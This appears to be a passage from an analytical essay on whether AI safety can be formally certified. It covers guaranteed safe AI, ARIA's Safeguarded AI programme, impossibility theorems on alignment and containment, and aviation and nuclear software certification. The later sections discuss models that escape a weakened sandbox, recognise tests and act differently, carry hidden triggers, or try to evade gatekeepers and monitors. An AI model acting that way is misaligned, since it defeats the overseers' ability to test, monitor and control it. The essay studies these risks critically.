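Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest including doubts about the model in the guarantee itself. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, and the system is proved safe relative to the model for $n$ steps, then

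$$P(\text{safe for } n \text{ steps}) \ge (1 - \epsilon)^n.$$

Suppose a system makes one decision an hour and we want 99% confidence that it stays safe for a year, which is 8,760 steps. Then $\epsilon$ can be at most about one in 870,000. The proof doesn't establish that $\epsilon$ is this small. By the zero-failure rule, showing it by observation takes about 2.6 million hours without a model error, or 300 years with one copy of the system. Three hundred copies could do it in a year, so this much testing might be acceptable for a reactor controller.

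That calculation assumes that future conditions resemble past ones. But an AI that searches for plans that are acceptable according to the model may find the ones the model is wrong about. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this danger for specifications as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The danger also applies to world models. A model that is right in 999,999 ordinary cases out of a million could be wrong about most of the cases a powerful optimiser picks out.

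### Hatfield-Dodds on over-claiming

Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a testing library with about a million users, and wants formal verification to be part of a varied research effort. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, however, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) argues that some papers promise far too much.

One objection is that even a small language model has too many parameters for verification tools, and that proofs are irrelevant if they treat the model's rounded arithmetic as exact. These are practical limits, as they were for the ACAS Xu networks, and they don't affect a design in which the verifier checks a proposed action without examining the network's internals. Omohundro replied that researchers have done a fair amount of work on verifying neural networks, and that the objection doesn't make proof less important for AI safety.

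The objection about world models is more serious. According to Hatfield-Dodds, the framework only moves the problem, because someone now has to show that the model matches reality, and the time would be better spent working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this, arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least puts them where regulators and the public can challenge them. That is a good reason to write the assumptions down, but doing so doesn't make them true, and the word "guaranteed" may lead people to forget them.

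Hatfield-Dodds thinks that requiring a synthesiser to prove that the DNA it makes is safe for humans means asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Much of the genetic material even in humans is poorly understood. Taken literally, his figure means the proof is out of reach for now but not impossible. Nobody can estimate the time needed to within a factor of ten, and AI might speed up the biology as it did the mathematics. Either way, anyone regulating synthesisers in 2026 will have to do so without such a proof.

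Hatfield-Dodds also doubts that verified ordinary code can compete with machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. In a reply under Dickson's post, the defenders argue that engineers should design systems so that their safety can be verified. Airbus did this with its flight software, and the same approach should work for the synthesiser's control program. It can't work for the immune system, which nobody can redesign. For a driving or diagnosis system, whether the approach is practical depends on how much performance its owners would give up.

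### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest practical test of these ideas is a British programme that began in mid-2024 under David Dalrymple, the paper's first author. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, has put £59 million into it. The programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials under mathematical safety guarantees, and so help build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

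ARIA has since changed direction twice. In November 2025 it cancelled an £18 million award for developing the AI that the gatekeeper system would need. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA redirected the money to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

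ARIA then dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the priority. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the speed of AI progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the programme's revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. Physical systems remain a later goal, but the programme is due to end in late 2027.

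The new work consists of software components with machine-checked security proofs. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* reports that £20 million is available. Each team of builders can receive £2.5 million to £3.5 million, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and a separate team of attackers tests their work in every eight-week cycle. An earlier American military programme is a good precedent, since the seL4 kernel and other verified components withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter.

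In December 2026, ARIA had still not announced which teams won the first round, so there was no verified component from that round to judge. On the physical side, ARIA highlights a project on the supply of medicines. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses. This is useful preparation, but the team has not yet produced a system with a demonstrated guarantee.

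ARIA's stated reason for moving the programme away from physical systems was the urgency of defending against AI-enabled attacks, not a failed attempt at a world model. The move doesn't by itself prove Dickson right. The programme now works in an area where exact models already exist, so for now it won't provide much evidence about the disputed ones.

### What cheaper proofs would settle

If proofs became easy to produce, people could afford to build a synthesiser that provably refuses to make anything on a given list, or the verified firewall that Dalrymple hoped to build. Easier proofs would also answer the complaint that formal methods don't scale beyond small programs, which progress so far has already largely answered. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to build verified software, so the two sides hardly disagree on this point.

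Proofs would not settle whether the list of dangerous sequences is complete, how much risk is acceptable, or how often a model of the body is wrong. Ammann's revised plan makes a similar point about the programme's own tools. As AI takes over the search for proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to audit carefully.

A tractability score in an expert survey does not show why the expert gave it. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked specialists in AI reliability and security to rate research approaches for importance and tractability. Forecasting AI capabilities came first, and six of the top ten approaches concerned better tests for dangerous capabilities, ahead of theoretical work. In June 2026 Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey of formal-methods experts on the same two qualities. An expert might rate guaranteed safe AI as intractable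 because proofs take too long, or because nobody can model a human body. The score would be the same, but only an expert who gave the first reason has had grounds to raise it since 2025.

A different kind of evidence could change the second expert's mind. Biologists could build a model that puts an upper limit on the danger of unfamiliar sequences, publish its predictions in advance, and have independent laboratories test them on harmless stand-ins. If the limits held, and the model still cleared most legitimate orders, Dickson's objection would be much weaker. Proof-writing agents could help check the model's mathematics, but the laboratories would still have to do the experiments.

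## Whether anyone can certify that a general-purpose AI is aligned

A verifier of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues propose checks what an AI system is about to do, without having to examine the AI itself. Developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, also want to know whether the model is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals they intended, including in situations nobody has tried.

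Since 2016, several researchers have published theorems that seem to rule out certifying that an AI is aligned. The theorems rule out less than the papers' titles suggest, and in some cases the main conclusion doesn't follow from the proof. Developers meanwhile rely on tests, but a model may behave differently when its input looks like a test.

### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, consider a program $R$ that takes the state of the world, $D$, as input and acts on the world. They assume that $R$ can simulate any other program and that its language includes a command, HarmHumans, that harms people. They call such a program containable if a control program can stop it whenever it would harm people and let it act otherwise.

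No control program can decide, for every program $R$ and input $D$, whether running $R$ on $D$ will harm people. The proof is the same as the one for run-time errors, with a harmful procedure, HarmHumans, in place of the error. A program that first runs some machine and then executes HarmHumans harms people exactly when the machine halts, so a control program that could always detect harm would also solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

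Even for one fixed program $R$, the question is undecidable if $R$ runs whatever program it finds in $D$, because $D$ can be any of infinitely many inputs. The proof doesn't depend on $R$ being intelligent. An ordinary laptop can also simulate any program, given enough memory, so a laptop with a harmful command is just as impossible to contain. The proof also requires that the machine actually run whatever it finds and then harm people, so it doesn't cover a superintelligence that could do this but never would.

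The definition of "containable" matters even more, because it requires the control program to allow every harmless action. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out containment that blocks some harmless actions as a precaution. The drone's geofence monitor does this when it interrupts a controller that was about to turn away. It still keeps any controller, even a superintelligent one, behind the fence, as long as the controller can't tamper with the monitor or the brakes.

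Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that restricting the programs would help, partly because developers would write a superintelligence in a general-purpose programming language. But C is also a general-purpose language, and Airbus has proofs about C programs because its engineers used only part of the language. Nobody knows whether a useful superintelligence could be built under similar restrictions, and the theorem doesn't cover this question.

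Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate how hard such problems get with the busy beaver problem, which asks how many symbols a machine of a given size can write before it halts. In 2016, about 40 machines with only five states were still unresolved. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a proof in Rocq, but no algorithm can solve the problem for every size.

### A gatekeeper for programs that AI writes

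Many AI agents write small programs and run them, so somebody has to decide which ones to allow. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper who decides from the code alone. The gatekeeper has one rulebook for permitting programs and another for refusing them, and each verdict needs evidence that a computer can check in finite time. There is no limit on how long the programs can run. The table shows, for three simple requirements, whether a rulebook can be complete without ever being wrong.

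| Requirement | Can a rulebook catch every violation? | Can a rulebook clear every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whatever the secret is | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

When a program takes a forbidden action, the input and the step at which it happens are proof of the violation. A leak may have no such proof. Suppose a program publishes ten values when the secret is 0 but only nine when it is 1. No finite record of the run can show whether the tenth value will never appear or the program is just slow. Similarly, a finite record can't show whether a request that is still unanswered will ever be answered.

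One of Pérez-Acle's examples is a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true. The conjecture is still an open problem, so the gatekeeper can't clear the program today. If someone proves the conjecture, the proof will serve as the certificate.

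For any sound rulebook, one can write a safe program that it never clears. The program searches for evidence that would clear it under the rulebook and performs the forbidden action if it finds any. Because the rulebook is sound, no such evidence exists, so the program searches forever and does no harm. Pérez-Acle shows that the program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's evidence. The program is also useless, so a gatekeeper loses nothing by refusing it.

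A time limit of $T$ steps makes all three requirements decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program for $T$ steps and watch. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right cannot do much better than this in the worst case. A program can run the checker on itself and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. If the checker answers well before the limit, its answer is wrong, so a checker that is always right needs roughly $T$ steps.

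A machine with $m$ bits of memory can take up to $2^m$ steps before it repeats a state. An always-correct checker for all such machines therefore needs on the order of $2^m$ steps for some of them, so the finite memory of real computers is little help to a checker that has to handle every program. This bound holds whether or not P = NP, whereas the NP-completeness of network verification makes it slow only if P ≠ NP.

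Such programs are rare unless someone writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Apart from the few programs whose behaviour the simulation could not determine, every unsafe program performed the forbidden action within 128 steps. Random programs are a poor model of the code an AI agent writes, and an agent trying to get past the gatekeeper could write code that exploits its weaknesses. A gatekeeper facing such an agent should give up completeness to keep soundness.

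Despite the theorem, a gatekeeper can work without a verdict on every program if it has a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. The Linux kernel already works this way when it loads small extension programs, admitting those it can prove safe and rejecting the rest. Pérez-Acle also advises that requirements specify something a program visibly does, such as calling an audit function before it changes any data, because a finite record can confirm that.

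### Accurate, trusted and as good as people

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) argue in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning* that an AI system certified as accurate must fall short of human reasoning. They prove that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once, under strict definitions of the three terms. An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, though it may say "don't know". A system is trusted by a group of people if they assume it is accurate. A human-level system can solve every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution.

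The simplest version of the proof uses a program that queries the system, $A$, about whether the program itself always halts. If $A$ answers "yes", the program loops forever. If $A$ gives any other answer, the program stops at once. A "yes" would be wrong, so an accurate $A$ never gives it, and the program stops. People who trust $A$ to be accurate can use this argument to prove that the program halts, but $A$ can never answer "yes".

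The theorem is correct, but it gives humans only a slim advantage. The human proof assumes that $A$ is accurate, and another AI system that trusts $A$ can give the same proof. One can also write a program that asks a mathematician, Alice, whether it halts and then does the opposite. If Alice is accurate, she can never say that the program halts, although her colleagues can prove that it does, so by this definition she doesn't reason at human level either.

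Panigrahy and Sharan acknowledge that looser definitions, which could still be useful in practice, may be compatible. They also distance themselves from an older argument that Gödel's theorem shows human minds are superior to machines. Their result still allows a system to be certified as accurate, but it implies that a certified system must say "don't know" to a few specially built questions, which is a minor limitation.

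### Sound, complete and fast

Agarwal's main result is that no procedure for certifying alignment can be sound, complete and fast for all AI systems, where "fast" means that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the system's size. A procedure can have any two of these properties. Reluplex-style verifiers are sound and complete, bound propagation is sound and fast, and a verifier that approves everything is complete and fast.

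Agarwal's finite-observation argument, one of two for the trilemma, fails when the verifier can read the parameters, as the threshold example showed. Agarwal's definition gives the verifier access to the whole system, but the proof covers only a verifier that tries inputs.

The trilemma doesn't need that argument. The argument about computation already shows that no sound and complete procedure is fast, so no procedure has all three properties. For ordinary networks, the argument about computation assumes that NP-complete problems have no fast solution. Agarwal concedes that the case of ordinary networks is also the relevant one for deployed language models, which are finite and so fall outside the strict scope of Rice's theorem.

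The remaining statement is about worst cases, and Agarwal's experiment shows how easily it can be misapplied. The experiment used interval analysis to try to prove that a network with two inputs and 32 ReLU units outputs at least 0.5 everywhere in a certain square. This worked for a region covering 49% of the square, but for the whole square the analysis proved only a lower bound of 0.0002. Agarwal presents the shortfall as the gap that the theorem guarantees.

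But each unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a square into at most

$$1 + 32 + \frac{32 \times 31}{2} = 529$$

pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so a complete verifier needs to solve at most 529 tiny linear programs. A laptop could settle the question in seconds, possibly by finding a counterexample, since the trained network was only 95% accurate. The gap came from a crude method, not from a limit on verification.

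Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims that verification has a limit that doesn't depend on computing power. The Kolmogorov complexity of a record is the length of the shortest program that prints it, so a record that looks random has high complexity. Hasan proves that, beyond a certain complexity, no fixed proof system can establish both that a record complies with a policy and that it is that complex. Hasan concludes from this that some compliant records cannot be certified.

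The conclusion doesn't follow, because a verifier can certify compliance without proving the record's complexity, which is the only part that can't be proved. If the policy is that a car stays below 50 kilometres per hour, the verifier can certify any compliant record by reading the speeds, however random the rest of the record looks.

### Building systems that must stop

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that nobody can certify arbitrary AI systems. They conclude that developers should build systems designed to allow guarantees, starting with a guarantee that they always halt. If such a system takes inputs of $L$ bits, a tester can run it on all $2^L$ inputs and use a "judge" program to decide whether each output is acceptable. They admit that this makes alignment decidable but not necessarily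 practical to check, and that a system that halts may still be misaligned.

One proposed example of a tractable limit is around $2^{80}$ steps. Even $2^{80}$ complete runs would cover only the ten-byte inputs, each about two English words long.

Their less demanding design runs the judge while the system is in use. If the judge rejects an output, the system instead returns a default output that the judge is known to accept. Every output returned is therefore acceptable regardless of how the model works, much as the drone's monitor works with any controller. A chatbot can use a polite refusal as its default, but there may be no acceptable default for a surgical robot halfway through an operation.

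Halting isn't quite enough for their argument, because safety on all inputs can be undecidable even for programs that always halt, as it was for programs with bounded loops. The check is finite because the input size is fixed.

The guarantee can also fail when developers run a model in a loop to build an agent, because the loop may never halt even though each call to the model does. Melo and colleagues would add a counter that ends the whole task after a set number of steps. The judge would also have to evaluate the agent's actions together, because a thousand small payments may be unacceptable in total even if each is acceptable alone.

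### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies that the difficulty remains in another form when AI is restricted to finite, halting machines. Exhaustive search can check any single finite system, but Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. According to Gumbau Mezquita, a certificate for a self-modifying AI has to cover whichever finite configuration the AI turns itself into next, so checking one configuration isn't enough.

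This reply works only if the AI can acquire memory without limit. On a machine with $m$ bits, any new program the AI writes for itself has to fit into the same $m$ bits. Every version it could become is therefore among the machine's $2^m$ states, and one exhaustive check would cover them all. That check would take far too much computation to carry out, and Gumbau Mezquita is right that a single finite system can be very hard to verify, but this is a practical limit. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out only a method that works for all statements. A particular safety property may still have a proof that covers systems of every size, just as a proof can show that a sorting routine works for lists of every length.

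Another theorem by Gumbau Mezquita concerns self-modification. Let $\Phi$ be the rule that turns each version of a program into the next, and suppose that it makes at least one safe program unsafe. Under some technical conditions, no algorithm can determine for every program whether $\Phi$ leaves its status, safe or unsafe, unchanged. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that even when we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can determine whether the next one will be. If so, only a system that has stopped changing could have a lasting certificate.

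The paper's own example refutes this conclusion. In that example, a program counts as safe if it returns an answer for every input, and $\Phi$ produces a version that answers at most one input. The next version is therefore always unsafe, and an algorithm that always prints "unsafe" predicts this perfectly. No algorithm can decide here whether the current version is safe, but the conclusion assumes we already know whether it is.

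Other rules for self-modification do cause the trouble that Gumbau Mezquita describes. Suppose the next version first runs a program stored in the current one and answers only after that program halts. Even if the current version is certified, predicting whether the next one will answer requires solving the halting problem, so no certifier can do it for every such system.

Developers can instead build a system that replaces itself only when the new version comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets the specification, and in which no version can alter the checker or this rule. If the original version is safe, every later version is safe by induction, and the system can keep changing forever. It will have to reject some good improvements because they lack a proof. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can make the theorem inapplicable, but counts this as a loss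 of generality. The generality lost is partly the freedom to install changes that nobody has verified, which few customers would miss.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that having one AI supervise another leads to an endless regress, because an adequate supervisor must be as capable as the system it supervises. Not every supervisor needs to be that capable. Lean's kernel is a small program that checks proofs written by far more capable AI models.

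### The specification the theorems assume

All these results assume that somebody else has supplied a specification. Alfonseca and colleagues assume a HarmHumans command, Melo and colleagues a judge, and Agarwal an alignment score. Nobody has written such a specification for a general-purpose AI. "Never deceive the user," like "detect every pedestrian," is not a formula.

It has been proved that no certifier can give the right verdict on every possible AI system, but none of the impossibility theorems rules out a certificate for one particular model. Such a certificate is missing because nobody can state precisely what it should certify. If somebody did, the amount of work needed to prove it would probably be the next obstacle, since even a very weak property of GPT-2 has proved hard to certify. Hardly anyone needs a certifier that works on every system, so the missing specification matters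 far more in practice than undecidability does.

### Test results in place of proof

Developers cannot yet guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* describes how people instead audit models for worrying tendencies before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents afterwards.

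To see what such an audit can and can't establish, suppose developers put a new model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (an isolated environment for running programs) and count how often it uses credentials or files from outside it. The model does so in 3% of scenarios, down from 40% for its predecessor.

If the new model also suspects a test in 95% of the scenarios, the lower figure could mean that it is better behaved than the old model, that it is better at spotting tests, or both.

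A short calculation shows how much this can matter. Let $a$ be the share of test scenarios in which the model suspects a test. Let $r_1$ be its failure rate in those scenarios and $r_0$ its failure rate in the others. The failure rate that the testers measure is

$$r = a\,r_1 + (1-a)\,r_0.$$

In the example, $r$ is 0.03 and $a$ is 0.95. If all the failures happened when the model suspected nothing, then

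$$r_0 = \frac{0.03}{0.05} = 0.6.$$

So, given these two figures, the model's failure rate in scenarios it takes to be real, $r_0$, could be anywhere from 0 to 60%. Running ten times as many scenarios of the same kind would measure $r$ more precisely but wouldn't narrow this range. In deployment, the model presumably suspects a test less often, so $r_0$ matters much more than it did in the test.

The 60% is a worst case rather than an estimate, because a model may suspect a test and still behave as it would otherwise. The bias could even go the other way, if a model that thinks a scenario is a game breaks rules it would keep when real people could get hurt. The test results alone don't show which of these is true.

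The zero-failure rule assumes that future inputs resemble the tested ones. Ladkin and Littlewood's software with a hidden maintenance mode broke that assumption by accident, and a model that recognises tests can break it systematically. Gumbau Mezquita constructs a series of programs in which each new version passes every existing test and fails the next one. The construction shows only that such a series can exist, but a trained model that recognises tests could come close to this pattern without anyone designing it to.

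### Whether better tests could fix this

No model can behave differently in a test scenario that is indistinguishable from real use. Testers can approach this by replaying real tasks in faithful copies of the systems where the model will work. That seems achievable with enough effort for routine work. It is much harder for rare and dangerous situations, such as an agent finding the credentials for a power grid, because testers can't give the model real access.

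They can also look separately at the scenarios in which the model doesn't seem to suspect it is being tested. If those make up 5% of the total, showing that $r_0$ is below 1% takes about 300 of them without a failure, or about 6,000 scenarios altogether. A large developer could afford that. But a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and the scenarios that don't arouse suspicion may be unusually easy.

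Monitoring a model in actual use avoids the need to stage a convincing test, but it provides evidence only after release. Developers typically have another AI model review an agent's actions and the reasoning it writes while planning them. However, the AI Security Institute's testing indicates that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening.

The most thorough solution would be to look inside the model. A verifier that could find where the model represents "this is a test", and trace the effects of that representation, would be like one that reads $\theta$ in Agarwal's example. Nobody can yet do this reliably for a large model, but none of the theorems rules it out.

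Test awareness is therefore mostly a limit that better methods could remove, though no one has shown that they will. Even then, behavioural tests could miss a model that misbehaves only after seeing a particular 40-digit number, because testers who don't know the number would need up to $10^{40}$ tests to find it. Testing every input is possible in principle, because a deployed model has a finite number of possible inputs, but like building the circuit for WS1S, nobody could ever do it in practice.

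An assurer can promise more about the model's surroundings than about the model. The sandbox in the made-up example was deliberately weak, to test how the model would respond to a security flaw. For a properly built sandbox, engineers could try to prove that no program inside it can read credentials stored outside. The proof would hold for every model, whether or not it identifies the situation as a test, as long as the hardware works as assumed. It wouldn't cover what a model does with credentials its users give it.

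## What certification rules and laws promise when no proof is available

Regulators have to decide whether aircraft, reactors and factory machines may operate, even though nobody has a proof for most of the software in them. Their rules therefore specify what suppliers may offer instead. Some accept evidence of how carefully the developers worked, while others limit what anyone may claim for software. Few separate proofs that are impossible from proofs that cost too much, though this distinction mattered less when neither could be obtained.

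### One catastrophic failure in a billion hours

Under the rules for airliners, the more harm a failure would do, the less likely it must be. Regulators call a failure catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Such a failure must be "extremely improbable", and no single fault may cause it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines "extremely improbable" as not expected to happen in the entire operating life of all aircraft of that type, which is a probability of about $10^{-9}$ per flight hour or less.

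Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains where the figure comes from. Suppose there are 100 aircraft of a type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, which makes about $10^7$ hours. Suppose also that each aircraft has ten systems, with ten potentially catastrophic failures apiece. To keep the expected total to about one, each of these 100 failures may have a rate of

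$$\frac{1}{10^7 \times 100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per hour}.$$

Manufacturers now build thousands of aircraft of a successful type. In a fleet of 100, a failure with exactly this rate has a 1% chance of ever happening. In a fleet of 5,000 with the same flying hours per aircraft, the chance is about 40%, which hardly fits the definition in words. But the FAA generally considers a calculation insufficient on its own and expects engineering judgment as well.

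Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a relay fails from records of other pumps and relays. But Butler and Finelli calculated that no practical amount of testing can establish a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ for software. According to the FAA's guidance, exhaustive testing of a complex system may be "impossible", because nobody can determine all its possible states, or "impractical", because there are too many tests to run. In either case, the applicant may use development assurance, a disciplined process for preventing and finding errors in the requirements, design and code.

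### Rigour in place of a failure rate

For software, the usual guide to this process is DO-178C, a standard from the American organisation RTCA. It assigns each program a level from A to E according to the worst that could happen if the program failed, and requires more work at higher levels. Rushby counts 66 objectives for a Level A program in the previous version, DO-178B, and 28 for a Level D program. The objectives included reviewing the requirements, tracing them through to the code and tests, and having people outside the development team do some of the checking.

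Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, quote the standard's warning that developing software to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software". The software has to meet objectives about correctness instead of the probability requirement that applies to the aircraft.

Rushby calls this a conundrum, since it isn't obvious why more evidence of correctness should mean fewer failures per hour. The proposed solution uses an idea from Littlewood, Strigini and Antonia Bertolino. Call a program perfect if it will never cause a safety failure, however long it runs. Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but careful development can make it more likely. For a single demand on the program,

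$$P(\text{fails}) \le P(\text{imperfect}) \times P(\text{fails} \mid \text{imperfect}).$$

Nuclear regulators assume that the software is certain to be imperfect and rely on testing to limit the probability that imperfect software fails. Aviation regulators in effect assume that imperfect software will fail, so the development process has to make imperfection as unlikely as failure is required to be.

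Rushby doubts that it does. By 2011, no crash in passenger service had been due to a software error, but software had contributed to several lesser incidents, which suggested a failure rate of around $10^{-7}$ per hour or worse. Aircraft software also undergoes a huge amount of testing for which developers claim no credit. If that testing limits the second factor to $10^{-3}$, the process may be reducing the chance of imperfection only to about one in 10,000. Rushby admits this estimate is rough, but it is much more believable than one in a billion.

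Others object to the substitution itself. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that it "falls far short of providing the assurance needed". In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) adds that nobody had demonstrated a reliable correlation between following a development process and product quality. He recommends giving up claims of ultra-low failure rates that nobody can demonstrate.

Daniels and Tudor reply by citing the service record. After nearly 30 years, with about 27,000 commercial jets flying, no airliner had been lost in passenger service because DO-178 software failed to implement its requirements. That record is impressive, but it doesn't establish a failure rate as low as $10^{-9}$ per hour. Even if each jet flew 3,000 hours a year with identical software, it would take 37 years without a failure to support that rate at 95% confidence. The record is also available only after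 people have flown on the aircraft.

Their wording leaves out accidents in which the software does exactly what its requirements specify. In 1993 an Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw, partly because its software held back the spoilers and reverse thrust until both main wheels carried weight. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a program pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified. A proof that the code met those requirements would have succeeded without preventing the accidents. Rushby concludes that requirements are the weak point, as do Daniels and Tudor.

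### What a formal proof earns

Developers who do have a proof can use it to replace some of their testing. DO-333, the formal methods supplement released with DO-178C, gives them certification credit without making them justify proof as an alternative method, as NASA notes in a summary of its research on the subject. Rushby describes two conditions: the formal model must be a conservative representation of the software, and the analysis must be sound.

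Testers normally have to show that their tests reached every part of the code. That makes no sense for a proof, which covers every input anyway. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, list what DO-333 requires instead:

- a proof for every requirement, with all its assumptions stated and justified;
- a check that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output;
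- a check that outputs depend only on the inputs they are supposed to depend on;
- a search for code that no requirement calls for.

People have to do the last search by review or non-formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot argue from computability theory that any practical formal tool would miss some superfluous code. As with run-time errors, though, the theory rules out only a tool that works for every program. To show that a particular program has no unreachable code, it is enough to find, for each statement, an input that reaches it.

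Airbus already used proof this way on parts of the A380, A350 and A400M. An engineer writes down what each C function should compute, another step produces the code, and a proof tool compares the two. The proofs replaced the tests of individual functions and took less effort overall, mostly because engineers could easily rerun them after a change. Airbus still tested the assembled program against its higher-level requirements, which were written in ordinary language. Dassault engineers tried proof on business-jet flight controls to show that abnormal inputs can't violate the program's internal assumptions. Abstract interpretation proved about 85% of these properties, and other proof tools handled the rest.

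DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, gives credit for a proof but does not require one. A supplier can choose testing because proof is too expensive, and doesn't have to disclose that reason. DO-178C's requirements therefore stay the same when proof becomes cheaper.

### The limit on software at Sizewell B

British nuclear regulators ask for a numerical failure rate, but they limit how low a rate can be claimed. In *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), the Office for Nuclear Regulation tells its inspectors that one failure in 10,000 demands is the best claim that can be justified for a single computer-based safety system. Littlewood used the same figure for the main protection system at Sizewell B. Even a claim of less than about 0.3 failures per demand needs a robust justification. The supplier must show excellent development work, and a team independent of the supplier must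 check the finished software.

The cap reflects how software fails. A steel beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine, but a program that handles one input correctly may fail on the next. *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications* (Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations, 1997) gives this discontinuity as the main reason that successful tests support only limited claims. The committee advised that safety cases should not need more reliability from software than anyone can demonstrate, a level it called "quite modest".

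Running enough tests is sometimes practical. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) reports a rate of 320 tests a second on one processor core for a control algorithm already in use. At that speed, the 4.6 million tests needed to support a claim of at most one failure in a million demands, with 99% confidence, take about four hours. A reactor protection system is slower to test because each demand is a simulated accident that unfolds over time. Even with a faster computer, the tests would still have to represent real accidents, and someone would still have to know the right response to each.

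At Sizewell B, a second system made up the difference. A minister told Parliament that the computer-based system would protect against all faults, and a non-computerised one against the "less unlikely" ones, as Hansard (1989) records. To see why this division makes sense, suppose that the plant may suffer an unprotected fault of each type at most once in ten million years. A fault that occurs once in 1,000 years needs protection that fails at most once in 10,000 demands, and the computer can supply that alone. A fault that occurs every year needs protection 1,000 times better. If the hard-wired system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and independently of the computer, together they provide

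$$10^{-4} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-7}.$$

Two computers would not have supported the same calculation. The Advisory Committee on the Safety of Nuclear Installations considered claims of extremely high reliability "not believable" if they assumed that different programs fail completely independently. When the most important safety functions need diverse protection, ONR therefore expects at least one of the systems to work without a computer. According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, the inspectorate also would not consent to the plant's operator switching the software on until it had an acceptable safety case.

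ONR applies its cap "with current techniques" and adds that future advances could justify a better figure. Treating the cap as a limit of current practice is better than calling higher reliability impossible. A proof of the protection software would be a natural reason to ask for a review of the cap.

### Safety levels and operating history

Many other industries use IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems. It gives each safety function, such as opening a relief valve when a reactor vessel overheats, a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. The table shows the failure rate each level allows for functions in continuous use, and how many hours without a failure an annex to the standard specifies for anyone relying on past operation.

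| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ | 3 million |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ | 30 million |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ | 300 million |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ | 3 billion |

Software takes on the level of the function it helps to perform. Ladkin and Littlewood point out that the standard does not require the supplier to demonstrate the corresponding rate, and they know of very few cases in which anyone has done so adequately. The standard instead recommends development methods, much as DO-178C does.

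Pre-existing software may not have followed those methods, so suppliers often turn to its operating history. How much history they need is open to interpretation. The annex requires enough hours to support the stricter end of each range, while Ladkin and Littlewood's table uses the looser end and requires a tenth as many. Their hypothetical client, seeking SIL 3 with 100 million failure-free hours, has more than enough evidence by their table but only a third of what the annex requires.

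The conditions on such claims matter more than the number of hours. Daniels and Tudor give the example of a program that mishandles February 29. Started on March 1, 2016, it would have run for 35,040 hours without a failure and then failed on February 29, 2020. The statistics are valid only if the chance of failure stays constant, and here failure became certain on that date.

Daniels and Tudor conclude that the method generally gives people too much confidence in software. Their conclusion is true of an operating system that runs for months, but it is too broad for a simple protection system. Ladkin and Littlewood note that if such a system returns to the same starting state after every demand, one response cannot affect the next. Assessors can then treat the demands as independent trials, provided they also know what kinds of demand to expect.

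### When the law lets cost decide

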